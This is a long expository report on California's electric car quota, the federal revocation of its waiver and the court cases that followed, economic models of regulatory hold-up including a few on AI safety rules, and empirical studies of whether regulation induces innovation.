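According to Veloz (2022), a group that promotes electric cars, the state's annual sales of electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose from 6,743 in 2011 to 17,839 in 2012, 39,805 in 2013, 58,663 in 2014, 64,134 in 2015, 72,683 in 2016 and 93,587 in 2017. In a market of about 2 million new cars a year or somewhat fewer, their share rose from less than 1 percent to about 5 percent. The table continues from 2018, when the new credit requirements began.

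| Year | Credits required, as a percentage of sales | Electric and plug-in hybrid share of new cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.5 | about 8% |
| 2019 | 7.0 | 7% |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 8% |
| 2021 | 12.0 | about 12% |
| 2022 | 14.5 | 19% |
| 2023 | 17.0 | 25.1% |
| 2024 | 19.5 | 25.5% |
| 2025 | 22.0 | 26.1% |
| 2026, third quarter | none in force | 19.1% |

The shares for 2019, 2020 and 2022 are from Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture*, and those for 2023 to 2025 are from the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *State's Progress on Zero Emission Vehicles*. The 2018 share is estimated from Veloz's sales figure. The 2021 share is calculated from growth rates in AV Daily News' *California ZEV Sales Near 18% of All New Car Sales in 2022*.

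Most battery-electric cars earned more than one credit, so the industry was further ahead of the rule than the two columns suggest. CARB's staff had expected the 2025 requirement to put electric technology in about 15 percent of new cars, according to *California*, or 10 percent, according to Legal Planet. The market had reached both figures by 2022. By then the requirement was probably having little effect on the industry as a whole, although some companies still needed to buy credits and others may have been preparing for stricter rules.

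CARB adopted those stricter rules in 2022. They required 35 percent of new cars to be zero-emission in model year 2026, 68 percent in 2030 and all of them from 2035. ICCT (2022), the research group that commissioned the Volkswagen road tests, explains that the new rule replaced credits with "values". An electric car would generally count once, whatever its range, so a 35 percent requirement meant roughly 35 percent of actual cars. Plug-in hybrids could still fill a limited part of the quota.

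By 2022 dealers already had good electric cars to sell, so the new rule mainly required wider adoption. The obstacles were price, charging and demand. Electric car sales grew very little between 2023 and 2025, and carmakers would have needed to raise the electric share of their sales by about 9 percentage points in a single year to reach the 2026 target with new cars alone.

### Why batteries became cheap

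Davis Vanguard reports a US Department of Energy estimate that car battery packs cost about 90 percent less in 2023 than in 2008, after inflation. The department puts the 2023 cost at $139 per kilowatt-hour, which is below the 1991 battery consortium's first goal of $150, even without adjusting that goal for inflation. The typical new electric car in 2024 could travel 283 miles on a charge, more than four times as far as in 2011.

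Much of the early battery progress came from portable electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for devices such as camcorders, and phone and laptop makers bought them in large numbers long before carmakers did. Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on nearly 7,000 small cells of the kind used in laptops, a supply that California's mandate had not created.

China then provided much of the scale. Its national government subsidized electric car purchases from about 2010 to the end of 2022, and electric and plug-in models made up 47.9 percent of vehicle sales there in 2025. California's market is much smaller, with about 447,000 electric and plug-in cars sold in 2023. Even at a generous 75 kilowatt-hours each, their batteries would total about 34 gigawatt-hours, less than 5 percent of the more than 750 gigawatt-hours that electric vehicles required worldwide that year.

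That calculation puts an upper limit on how much California's purchases could have lowered costs in 2023, but it understates the state's influence in earlier years, when the world market was tiny and Tesla was trying to survive. Other states copied the mandate, and China based its 2017 credit system partly on California's. It is therefore hard to estimate how much of the 90 percent fall came from other causes, but most of it probably did, given how many batteries went into electronics before 2010 and into Chinese cars afterwards.

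### Congress revokes the waiver

EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers. Other states may adopt the standards a waiver covers, so California's loss of a waiver affects them too. California and 11 other states account for 29 percent of US new vehicle sales, according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*.

In February 2025 EPA sent Congress three waivers, including the one for the 2035 rule, and called them "rules". The label mattered because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent federal rule by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The Act also makes it very hard for a later administration to restore what Congress cancels. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief.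 Congress voted to cancel all three waivers, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

California and ten other states sued the same day. Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* summarizes their argument that a waiver is a decision about one state's application, not a general rule, and that EPA's relabeling of the waivers was a pretext. The states also pointed out that Congress's auditors and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded the act did not cover these waivers.

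At a February 2026 hearing on the government's motion to dismiss the case, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that California's argument was legally untested but also saw "some irregularity" in the process, California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reports. Much of the dispute since then has been over who may join the case. Gilliam had refused to let an electric vehicle trade group join the states' side, and had also kept out groups that wanted to defend the repeal. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that three groups representing carmakers or dealers were entitled to join. The case was still undecided in early November.

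EPA tried the same method again in June 2026, sending Congress four older waivers. DieselNet's *US judge blocks EPA effort to repeal California emission waivers* (2026) lists among them the 2012 clean car program, greenhouse gas standards for cars from 2009, and rules for garden equipment. Writing for an advocacy group, Reichmuth argues in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* (2026) that EPA wanted to remove standards California could fall back on after losing the newer ones.

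This time California sued before Congress voted. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to restore the earlier position while the case continued, because the waivers stated that they were not rules. The administration appealed. In November senior Republican senators joined in asking the appeals court to overturn her decision, arguing that the act bars courts from interfering. Shepardson reports that the Senate had by then effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure for these waivers.

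Howell's reasoning helps California's first case, which involves the same dispute over the word "rule". But the remedy is harder to get in California's case, because Gilliam would have to set aside resolutions that Congress had passed and the president had signed, whereas Howell could stop an agency before Congress acted.

### The rules left in late 2026

California has no electric car quota in force. The 2012 quota ended with the 2025 model year, and the repeal blocked its replacement. In September 2025 CARB issued emergency regulations that let companies use its older emission standards, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade association, notes that these did not extend the sales requirement.

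CARB is writing new standards that would add to the 2022 rule if the state wins in court and replace it if the state loses. *California sets timeline for developing post-Trump vehicle emission rules* (Nieves, 2025) reports that the agency planned to publish a staff report in the fall or winter of 2026 and adopt the new rules by summer 2027. In June 2026 its staff were still collecting suggestions for the program, which *Public Workshop Drive Forward Light-Duty Vehicle Program* (California Air Resources Board, 2026) describes as being for the "2030s and beyond". The new standards would also need a waiver, and the planned 2027 adoption is a year before the next presidential election.

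The federal government has been loosening its own standards. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing fuel economy standards to zero, which removed most of the reason to buy Tesla's fuel economy credits. That December the administration moved to roll back the standards themselves. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, and in May it moved to loosen limits on other pollutants.

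Electric cars reached a record 29.1 percent of California's new car sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), partly because buyers were hurrying to use a federal tax credit that ended on September 30. A year later the share had fallen to 19.1 percent. The quota and the tax credit ended within months of each other, so it is unclear how much the loss of each contributed to the drop. Fully electric cars still made up 16.3 percent of sales in California, compared with 6.4 percent nationally, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3 as 12,000 Drivers Benefit* (2026). The state was also paying people to buy their first electric car, and 12,000 had used the program.

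### Whether the mandate was early, lucky or persistent

The sales figures show that battery cars could succeed, but not that CARB could predict which technology would succeed or when. Daniel Sperling, who co-wrote the history of the original mandate and later sat on CARB's board, told the Davis Vanguard that after driving an early prototype he thought it "a superior technology" for consumers. Batteries did eventually reach the price the consortium had wanted. But battery cars took decades to succeed, and CARB was similarly confident in 2003 about fuel-cell cars, which are still rare.

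Better evidence supports the view that progress elsewhere rescued the mandate. CARB changed its quotas repeatedly in the 1990s and 2000s without getting a cheap battery, and sales rose sharply only after electronics companies and then Chinese manufacturers had driven costs down. Sperling himself says it was not obvious which technology would win until battery costs fell. On this account, California would still have had affordable batteries without any mandate, though perhaps a few years later.

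Without the mandate, there might have been no Tesla, which is the best argument for persistence. CARB weakened the mandate many times but never abolished it, so a system for paying successful companies already existed when lithium-ion batteries became good enough for cars. Tesla was still small when it received its credit income in early 2013. Investors might have supported the company anyway, but the credits made that easier, and Tesla's success put pressure on every other carmaker.

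CARB's persistence seems to have mattered more than any particular deadline, but mainly because it helped companies sell a technology that had improved for other reasons. The waiver dispute also shows that even a long-standing mandate can be fragile. CARB kept some version of its quota for 35 years, through lawsuits and several failed forecasts, and lost it when a federal majority changed.

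## Economic models of when firms believe a technology-forcing threat

When California adopted its electric car quota in 1990, senior managers at General Motors expected to negotiate it down later, and they were right. Economists call this problem regulatory hold-up and have studied it since the 1980s, often using car exhaust limits as their example. If no firm does the research that a standard requires, enforcing it could close factories or make products far more expensive, so a regulator that cares about the public will probably relax it. Firms can foresee this, and they may all do best if none of them meets the standard.

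Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, calls a technology-forcing rule time-inconsistent because the government has good reason to announce it but also has good reason to drop it at the deadline if firms have not prepared.

### A game between two firms

In this invented example, two identical firms face a standard that neither can yet meet. Research costs each firm $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of producing a compliant product. A firm that cannot comply loses $500 million if the regulator enforces the rule and nothing if the regulator gives way. If neither firm can comply, the chance of enforcement is only 10 percent, because enforcement would shut down the whole industry. If at least one firm can comply, the chance is 90 percent.

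Research helps a firm only if it succeeds and the regulator would otherwise have penalized the firm. Investing is therefore worthwhile when

q × s × L > C, or q > C / (s × L)

C is the cost of research, s is its chance of success, L is the loss from enforcement, and q is the chance that the regulator enforces the rule if this firm cannot comply. Here the threshold for q is 100 / (0.5 × 500), or 40 percent.

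If the rival does no research, q is 10 percent, so investing is a waste of money. If the rival invests, it succeeds half the time, so q is the average of 90 and 10 percent, or 50 percent, and investing is the better choice. The table gives one firm's expected cost in millions of dollars.

| | Rival invests | Rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 225 | 125 |
| Firm does not invest | 250 | 50 |

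The game has two stable outcomes. If each firm expects the other to invest, both invest, since 225 is less than 250. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither invests, since 50 is less than 125. Both firms are much better off in the second case, so they have a reason to agree not to invest. The Justice Department accused the carmakers of something similar in 1969.

A regulator can rule out the outcome in which neither firm invests by raising the 10 percent figure above 40 percent, because investing is then each firm's best choice whatever its rival does. But if the regulator is too soft after one firm succeeds, and the 90 percent figure falls below 70 percent, q is below 40 percent even when the rival invests, and neither firm has a reason to do research.

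The threshold also depends heavily on the chance that the research succeeds. If that chance is 20 percent, the threshold is 100 percent, so research only breaks even when enforcement is certain. At 10 percent, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion for research to be worthwhile. Firms that see no route to compliance may therefore spend on lobbying instead, even if they believe the deadline will be enforced.

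The closest published model is in *Green Technology Development and Adoption* by Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2016), where the chance that a regulator enforces a stricter standard also rises with the share of firms able to meet it. They find that this approach can encourage development more effectively than ignoring what the industry can do. But when competition is intense, a regulator that is too quick to enforce may discourage a firm from developing the technology, because more firms then adopt it once it exists, which reduces the marketing advantage of having it.

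### Holding back research

*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao 1988) models carmakers that hold back research to influence later standards. According to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006), the industry chooses its research jointly, and the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance. If the regulator also doesn't know how much the industry could achieve, the industry has a reason to invest too little in research, because good results would reveal that it could meet a stricter standard.

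Yao's carmakers avoid research because success may lead to a stricter rule, which economists call the ratchet effect. Firms in the two-firm game avoid it for a different reason, which is that the regulator may not enforce the current rule. Treating the industry as a single decision-maker makes most sense where companies share research or agree not to compete over it. It leaves out the possibility that one company will do the research while the others hold back.

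In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, firms do research to make compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard in light of the results, and the firms then compete for customers. In a numerical example with a single firm, a regulator that can commit to its first standard achieves 98 percent of the possible benefit to society. If it cannot commit, the firm does no research, the regulator adopts a weaker standard, and the benefit falls to 83 percent.

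That fall is fairly small because Puller assumes that firms can meet any standard if they spend enough on each product. Applied to the 1975 standard, this means carmakers could always comply by building a very expensive car. Firms would have no such fallback under a rule that demands something nobody can do at any price, so society would lose more if they failed to invest.

### Firms that gain when the rule is enforced

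In Puller's model with two competing firms, the regulator achieves 99 percent of the possible benefit even though it cannot commit to a standard in advance. Neither firm can safely hold back on research, because the other could do more, persuade the regulator to tighten the standard, and leave its rival with higher costs.

Puller gives several examples of firms that seem to have behaved this way. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, and supported an international agreement to phase CFCs out. Its smaller competitors were far behind. The oil company Unocal applied for a patent on cleaner gasoline in 1990 and gave California's regulator research showing that such fuel was affordable, but didn't mention the patent. The state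 adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. These cases show that the incentive exists, but a company may also support a strict rule because it expects one anyway.

The two-firm game can include this incentive. Suppose that when the regulator enforces the rule, a firm that alone complies gains G from customers who leave its rival. A lone investor has a 45 percent chance of collecting G (0.5 × 0.9), so its expected cost falls from $125 million to $125 million minus 0.45 × G. This is below the $50 million cost of doing nothing once G exceeds about $167 million. One firm will then invest even if it expects the other not to, so the outcome in which neither invests is no longer an equilibrium.

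An entrant with no existing product to protect would need a larger gain, about $222 million, because it loses nothing if it stays out. But it also gains nothing if all the firms fail together, so the established firms would have to pay it to cooperate. Tesla was in roughly this position when it sold credits to other carmakers.

Tradable permits create such a gain by design. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, study firms that refuse to make irreversible investments so that the government will have to cancel its rule. They show that tradable permits can solve this problem, whereas an emissions tax may not. A plausible reason is that a firm that has invested can sell its spare permits to those that have not, and the permits are worth more when fewer firms invest. They also find that all firms may invest even if the permit price is low and nobody trades.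 Few trades can therefore mean that a permit system has worked. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, explore another solution, in which taxes pay for subsidies.

An independent supplier can also break the deadlock. Suppose a supplier faces the same $100 million cost and 50 percent chance of success, and could sell its device to both firms for $150 million each if the regulator enforced the rule. Its expected revenue is 0.5 × 0.9 × $300 million, or $135 million, so it will invest even if neither customer does. However, it must expect them to buy the device. When California certified independent firms' devices in 1964, the carmakers did not buy them.

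Firms' responses also depend on how much their costs differ. *Voluntary green technology adoption* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2024) finds that competitors with similar costs will collude to delay a stricter rule by not adopting the technology, while a firm with much lower costs tends to adopt it to bring about the rule. In Puller's model, a fairly large difference in costs can even lead to more research when the regulator does not commit to a rule than when it does.

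Puller's result weakens if competitors can copy an invention. When 40 percent of each firm's research also benefits its rival, research falls by half, and at 80 percent it stops. He warns that the results depend on the equations and numbers he chose, so the 99 percent figure is not a forecast for any real industry.

### Usable penalties and the power to delay

A smaller penalty can be more effective if the regulator is willing to use it. In the two-firm game, suppose the regulator replaces the $500 million loss with a $250 million fee, which it will charge 90 percent of the time even if nobody complies. The chance of enforcement needed to make firms invest rises from 40 to 80 percent, but the actual chance rises from 10 to 90 percent, so both firms invest. The fee must still exceed $200 million, the cost of research divided by its chance of success, or firms will choose to pay it rather than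 attempt the research, even if the fee is certain. The noncompliance penalties for diesel engines were a real-world attempt to find a charge that a regulator could use.

A threat to regulate can be credible without being certain. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* describes situations in which a government does best to regulate with some probability rather than always, and in which firms have reason to believe the threat.

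In Kleit's model, an agency always wants to enforce the standard, but a chief executive, such as a president, would prefer to relax it if firms have not prepared. The firm doesn't know whether the executive is strong enough to overrule the agency. A strong executive would set the standard at whatever the firm had already achieved plus a modest last-minute improvement. Early research would then save the firm nothing, because it would only raise the standard.

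Kleit calculates how likely a strong executive can be before the firm stops complying. The limit is about 55 percent if the government cares almost as much about the future as the present and late improvements cost no more than early ones. It falls to about 43 percent if late improvements cost several times as much. Higher late costs give the firm more reason to comply, but this is outweighed by how much more painful they make enforcement for the government. If the government cares mainly about the present, perhaps because an election is near, the limit can be 20 percent or lower.

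A firm in this model either meets the standard or misses it by a lot, because even a strong executive would let the agency enforce the rule after a narrow miss. So a large shortfall across an industry is not good evidence that the standard was impossible, because firms may have expected relief and stopped trying.

Kleit concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" for firms to believe it. This fits the contrast between the exhaust limits, which only Congress could delay for long, and the airbag rule, which the agency could postpone itself. But a government that cannot grant delays will also enforce standards that are impossible to meet, so the models support making delay difficult but still possible.

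Even an agency that wants to enforce a rule may lose the power to do so. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) describes a "political hold-up" in which a firm chooses a technology that would become much more expensive under regulation, so its customers, who also vote, oppose the rule. Their example is Uber, which built a large user base and relied on it to resist restrictions. Gratton and Lee argue that handing the decision to experts won't help if a simple majority can overrule them, and recommend protections that only a larger majority can remove. California's quota had no such protection in 2025, when Congress revoked the state's waiver by simple majority.

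### Models of competing AI developers

Some recent models deal with safety rules for AI, but most assume the rules will be enforced. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it. A weak minimum standard on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts its safety spending and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and leave both firms better off. The penalties in the model are strict, so neither firm considers whether the regulator will back down.

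Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, doesn't find this backfiring effect in a model with one developer and several competing customers. In the model, minimum standards raise safety investment, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and treats safety investment as buying more training data, which reduces errors at a predictable rate, so the model fits routine improvement better than research that might fail.

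*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding firms whose models comply better than their competitors' models. Firms then do more than the minimum, for much the same reason that a firm in the two-firm game invests when it gains from being ahead. A regulator could run this contest only if it could rank models by how well they complied.

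*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models how fast two firms choose to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate that neither can change. There is no regulator, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, as in the two-firm game.

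Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a race among three developers with a common limit on the computing power each uses to make models more capable. In the main scenario, a race has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every developer to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the chance to 53.6 percent, while the common limit reduces it to 4.1 percent. These figures follow from assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real risk, but they suggest that requiring more safety research may achieve much less if the race continues at full speed. Gan also notes that the White House accord on AI safety, which six companies signed in September 2026, has no penalties.

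*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) does examine whether regulators will do their job, and finds that they need rewards or a reputation to protect. But it does not fully model the race between developers. None of these models combines uncertain safety research with a rule that the regulator might drop, so the environmental models are still the closest guide to how developers would respond to such a rule.

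### When success is hard to see

The two-firm game assumes that everyone knows what research costs and how likely it is to succeed. In practice, firms usually know more about both than the regulator does, and they have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. They may also be wrong, as General Motors was about the three-way catalytic converter. A regulator that misjudges the cost may set a penalty too small to justify the research, or one so large that nobody expects the regulator to impose it.

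The game also assumes that the regulator can tell whether a firm has succeeded. Puller's model makes the same assumption, since the regulator observes each firm's innovation before revising the standard. Suppose instead that the official test passes 60 percent of products that meet the standard and 20 percent of those that don't. A firm that does no research passes 20 percent of the time. A firm that invests $100 million has a 50 percent chance of meeting the standard, so it passes 40 percent of the time. That 20-point improvement is worth $100 million if enforcement is certain and less if it isn't. The probability of enforcement needed for the investment to break even therefore rises from 40 to 100 percent, even though the difficulty of the research and the size of the penalty haven't changed. The firm might do better to spend its money on learning to pass the test.

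## What studies since 1991 show about regulation and innovation

Most models of regulatory hold-up treat the research that a rule requires as a cost, which firms pay only to avoid a penalty or get ahead of a rival. In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that this research often pays for itself, and economists have been testing his claim ever since. Few of their studies concern rules that required something nobody could yet do, but the studies as a whole provide most of the statistical evidence on whether regulation causes innovation.

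### Porter's claim and the main objection

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) traces the full argument to a 1995 article by Porter and Claas van der Linde, who drew on case studies. They argued that pollution is often wasted material, so a company that has to reduce it may find a cheaper way to make its product. A rule can draw managers' attention to the waste, and it makes investing in cleaner methods less risky because competitors have to act too. Porter and van der Linde meant well-designed rules, and they accepted that innovation would not always cover the cost of compliance.

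Technology forcing requires only the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that regulation induces innovation. The 1970 exhaust limits could lead to a working catalytic converter whether or not carmakers profited from it. The strong form holds that innovation covers the cost of complying, and it matters mainly because firms that expect to profit have less reason to fight a rule.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in 1995 that firms do not pass up profits. If a factory could recover $1.5 million of metal from its waste water by spending $1 million on a filter, it would buy the filter without a regulator's prompting. Even if managers miss such opportunities, officials seem unlikely to spot them first.

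Ambec and colleagues describe several replies. One is that managers do not always do what is best for the company. A manager may put off installing the filter because the work comes now and the savings come later, or may exaggerate its cost to get a bigger budget. A legal requirement makes both harder. Another is that each firm does too little research because competitors may copy its inventions, so a rule that makes all firms do more can leave them all better off. David Popp adds that returns to research are very uneven. A few inventions repay their cost many times over, so researchers can find cases with very large savings even if the average rule costs firms money.

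These replies show how Porter could be right in particular cases, but they give no reason to expect most rules to pay for themselves. The argument about careless managers also barely applies to technology forcing. In 1970 nobody had made a cheap catalytic converter that would last 50,000 miles, so carmakers had not overlooked one.

### Research spending, patents and productivity

In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared what American industries spent on controlling pollution with what they spent on research. When pollution control spending rose by 1 percent, research spending rose by 0.15 percent. They found no significant link between pollution control spending and the number of patents.

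Jaffe and Palmer counted all of an industry's research and patents, most of which had nothing to do with pollution. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) add in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that Jaffe and Palmer treated regulated firms as the only inventors, although equipment suppliers do much of the inventing. Studies limited to environmental patents usually find that stricter regulation is associated with more of these patents, but the relevant patents are difficult to identify. Taylor and colleagues calculate that one well-known early study, by Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody, missed almost 94 percent of patents for controlling sulfur pollution.

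A study of American manufacturers from 1983 to 1992 found that extra monitoring and enforcement gave firms no additional incentive to innovate. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite it in *Regulation and Innovation*, a review published in 2025 by the UK's Innovation and Research Caucus. The finding is consistent with the models of hold-up, in which firms respond to the penalty they expect when a standard binds, because a few more inspections may not change that expected penalty much.

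The evidence for the strong form is weaker. One early study estimated that sulfur rules had slowed productivity growth at American power companies by 43 percent in the 1970s. Another found that Los Angeles oil refineries were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air pollution rules. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven countries and tested Porter's whole argument. They found that stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, which improved business performance, but the direct cost of the rules outweighed this gain. The effect may also depend on how long after the change it is measured. In 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but later gains had more than offset this loss by the fourth year.

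### Sulfur scrubbers

Taylor and colleagues studied one technology, the scrubber, in detail. Scrubbers remove sulfur dioxide, a lung irritant that also causes acid rain, by bringing a power plant's exhaust gas into contact with a material such as wet limestone. A London power station had one in 1926, and the US government began funding research on sulfur control in 1955. But inventors usually filed no more than four US patents a year in the field before Congress required national air standards in 1970, and at least 76 a year afterwards.

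The dates of laws and regulations, including one serious bill that failed, accounted for 39 percent of the year-to-year variation in these patents. Government research spending accounted for 4 percent. In a narrower set of patents, chosen by searching titles and abstracts, regulation accounted for 64 percent, and research spending still had a negligible effect.

These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Taylor and colleagues counted regulation as present in years when they thought inventors were likely to be responding to a rule, which gave them some freedom to match the peaks in patenting. Patents also miss much of what public research achieved. In 1972 EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant in Tennessee Valley Authority territory, and Taylor and colleagues call the facility key to the scrubbers used around the world today. Annual research budgets may also be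 a poor guide to when companies will patent what they learned from the research.

The scrubber rules fell somewhere between following technology and forcing it. EPA had to base its 1971 standard for new plants on controls that had been adequately demonstrated. Power companies argued in court that scrubbers did not qualify, with some justification, because early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Operators learned to run them better, and operating costs fell by about 17 percent each time the total electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a scrubber halved in twenty years.

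Stricter rules also changed what people tried to invent. In 1979 EPA required new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide they could have emitted. Commercial methods of cleaning coal before burning it removed less than 30 percent of the sulfur, and patents for them fell steeply. Some inventors moved to dry scrubbers, which were cheaper than wet ones but removed less sulfur. In 1990 Congress introduced tradable pollution permits. Most power companies then found it cheaper to burn low-sulfur coal at many plants and install wet scrubbers at a few, so the expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared.

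### Car patents under technology-forcing rules

The most direct test of technology forcing is *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, by Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007). They searched American patents by keyword and technical class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. This left 2,098 patents on car emission controls that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. They rose again around 1990, when Congress ordered further cuts of 35 percent in hydrocarbons and 60 percent in nitrogen oxides by 1994.

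Lee and colleagues used the estimated cost of emission controls to measure how strict the rules were. They divided the years into seven periods and found that patents rose with this cost in only two, 1970 to 1973 and 1990 to 1993, which were close to the two laws. Around 1980 the link was weakly negative, although limits were still tightening. Lee and colleagues suggest that firms eased off because Congress had postponed the deadlines in 1977. Engineers had also demonstrated the three-way catalyst by then, so there was less left to invent.

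For their cost measure, Lee and colleagues assumed that the price of the devices did not change from 1970 to 1972, or from 1984 until the new limits took effect in 1994. Changes in the measure during these two periods, which matter most, must therefore have come largely from something else, probably the number of cars sold. The rise in patents around the two laws and the fall between them are more convincing evidence than the regression.

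Both carmakers and suppliers responded, and suppliers filed somewhat more of the patents. This supports the idea that an independent supplier can break a deadlock among regulated firms.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether the rules gave American firms an advantage over foreign ones, as Porter had predicted. Palmer, Oates and Portney had doubted this, partly because other rich countries' rules were not very different. In the early 1970s, however, American exhaust limits were among the strictest in the world. Patents by six leading American firms rose with compliance costs in those years, even after allowing for foreign firms' patents. But the result was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Lee and colleagues averaged costs over three years. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), describes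 the American lead as temporary.

In another paper, Lee and colleagues compared emission patents with 6,357 patents on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Both rose in the 1970s and 1990s and fell in the 1980s. This time they estimated a single average effect for the whole period. Airbag patents rose with the cost of safety equipment, but seat belt patents did not, plausibly because seat belts already worked well. Emission patents were not significantly linked to the cost of emission controls.

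Lee and colleagues attribute this last result to the scarcity of new emission rules in the 1980s. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends on how researchers divide up the years. Emission patents also tended to follow car patents in general in this analysis, but not in the other one. The 1970 law very probably increased inventive activity, given how suddenly patents rose, but these studies do not reliably estimate how much.

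### Fuel taxes and standards for new cars

Many economists prefer taxes to standards because a tax keeps rewarding firms for cutting pollution even after they would have met a standard. In 2016 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that higher fuel prices, including taxes, encouraged firms to patent cleaner car technologies. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, separated fuel taxes from the rest of the fuel price and compared their effects with those of standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions. They examined 34,622 car inventions from 2000 to 2016, all with patent applications in Europe, Japan and the United States.

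They measured the strictness of a binding standard as:

Strictness = (A − T) / n

The annual improvement a standard requires is the average car's current carbon dioxide emissions minus the latest target, divided by the number of years left to reach it. In 2009 new cars in the European Union averaged 145.7 grams per kilometre, and the target for 2015 was 130, so the required improvement was 15.7 / 6, or about 2.6 grams per kilometre a year. If carmakers made no progress for three years, the required annual improvement would double. Earlier studies had used the level of the standard instead and found no reliable effect from climate standards, perhaps because many of those standards required little or no change from what carmakers were already doing.

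Standards consistently increased patents for clean technologies, especially electric cars and hydrogen fuel cells. Fuel taxes also seemed to increase them, but pre-tax fuel prices did not. A plausible reason is that firms planning several years of research can rely more on a tax or an announced target than on oil prices, which go up and down.

The European target required a cut of only 11 percent in six years, so this is evidence about fairly mild standards. Rozendaal and Vollebergh also had to estimate how much each country's policies mattered to each firm, based on where the firm had filed patents before 2000. Almost half of the applicants had filed none by then, so they assigned those applicants the average of the others. Standards tightened in Europe and the United States at about the same time, around 2010, which makes their effect harder to separate from other changes in the industry.

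### Why the reviews disagree

Tests of the narrow form of the Porter hypothesis, that flexible rules induce more innovation, have produced the most contradictory results. In *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, Herzer (2025) tested it with data from 14 countries between 1990 and 2015, using an OECD index of environmental policy. A one-point increase in the strictness of taxes and permit trading was associated with about 38 percent more private spending on environmental research. Emission limits and other standards had no significant effect. The table compares these results with those of the five earlier studies he discusses.

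| Study | Measure of innovation | Effect of taxes and permit trading | Effect of standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanoie and others, 2011 | Whether a firm has an environmental research budget | None for taxes | Positive for performance standards, none for technology standards |
| Fabrizi and others, 2018 | Patents | Positive | Mostly none |
| Hassan and Rousselière, 2022 | Patents | None | Positive |
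| D. Zhang and others, 2022 | Patents | None | Positive |
| Prokop and others, 2023 | Patents | Negative where strict | Positive where strict |
| Herzer, 2025 | Private research spending | Positive | None |

Herzer blames much of the disagreement on an older version of the index, which four of the earlier studies used. It grouped government research funding with standards, and guaranteed prices for renewable electricity with taxes. Researchers using it could therefore credit standards with patents that public money had paid for. The newer index puts both kinds of support in a separate category. But his own data has only 176 observations and leaves out the United States, Japan and Germany, where much of the world's car research takes place. The index also does not distinguish a standard that requires an existing filter from one that requires a filter nobody has built.

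Researchers also disagree about what counts as flexible. Ambec and colleagues include performance standards, because firms can choose how to meet them. Herzer groups them with other standards and contrasts them with taxes. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 58 papers and concluded that flexible regulation fosters innovation. But they also found that "command and control" rules, meaning standards and other direct requirements, had the most consistent and effective influence. The two findings conflict less if many of those rules were performance standards.

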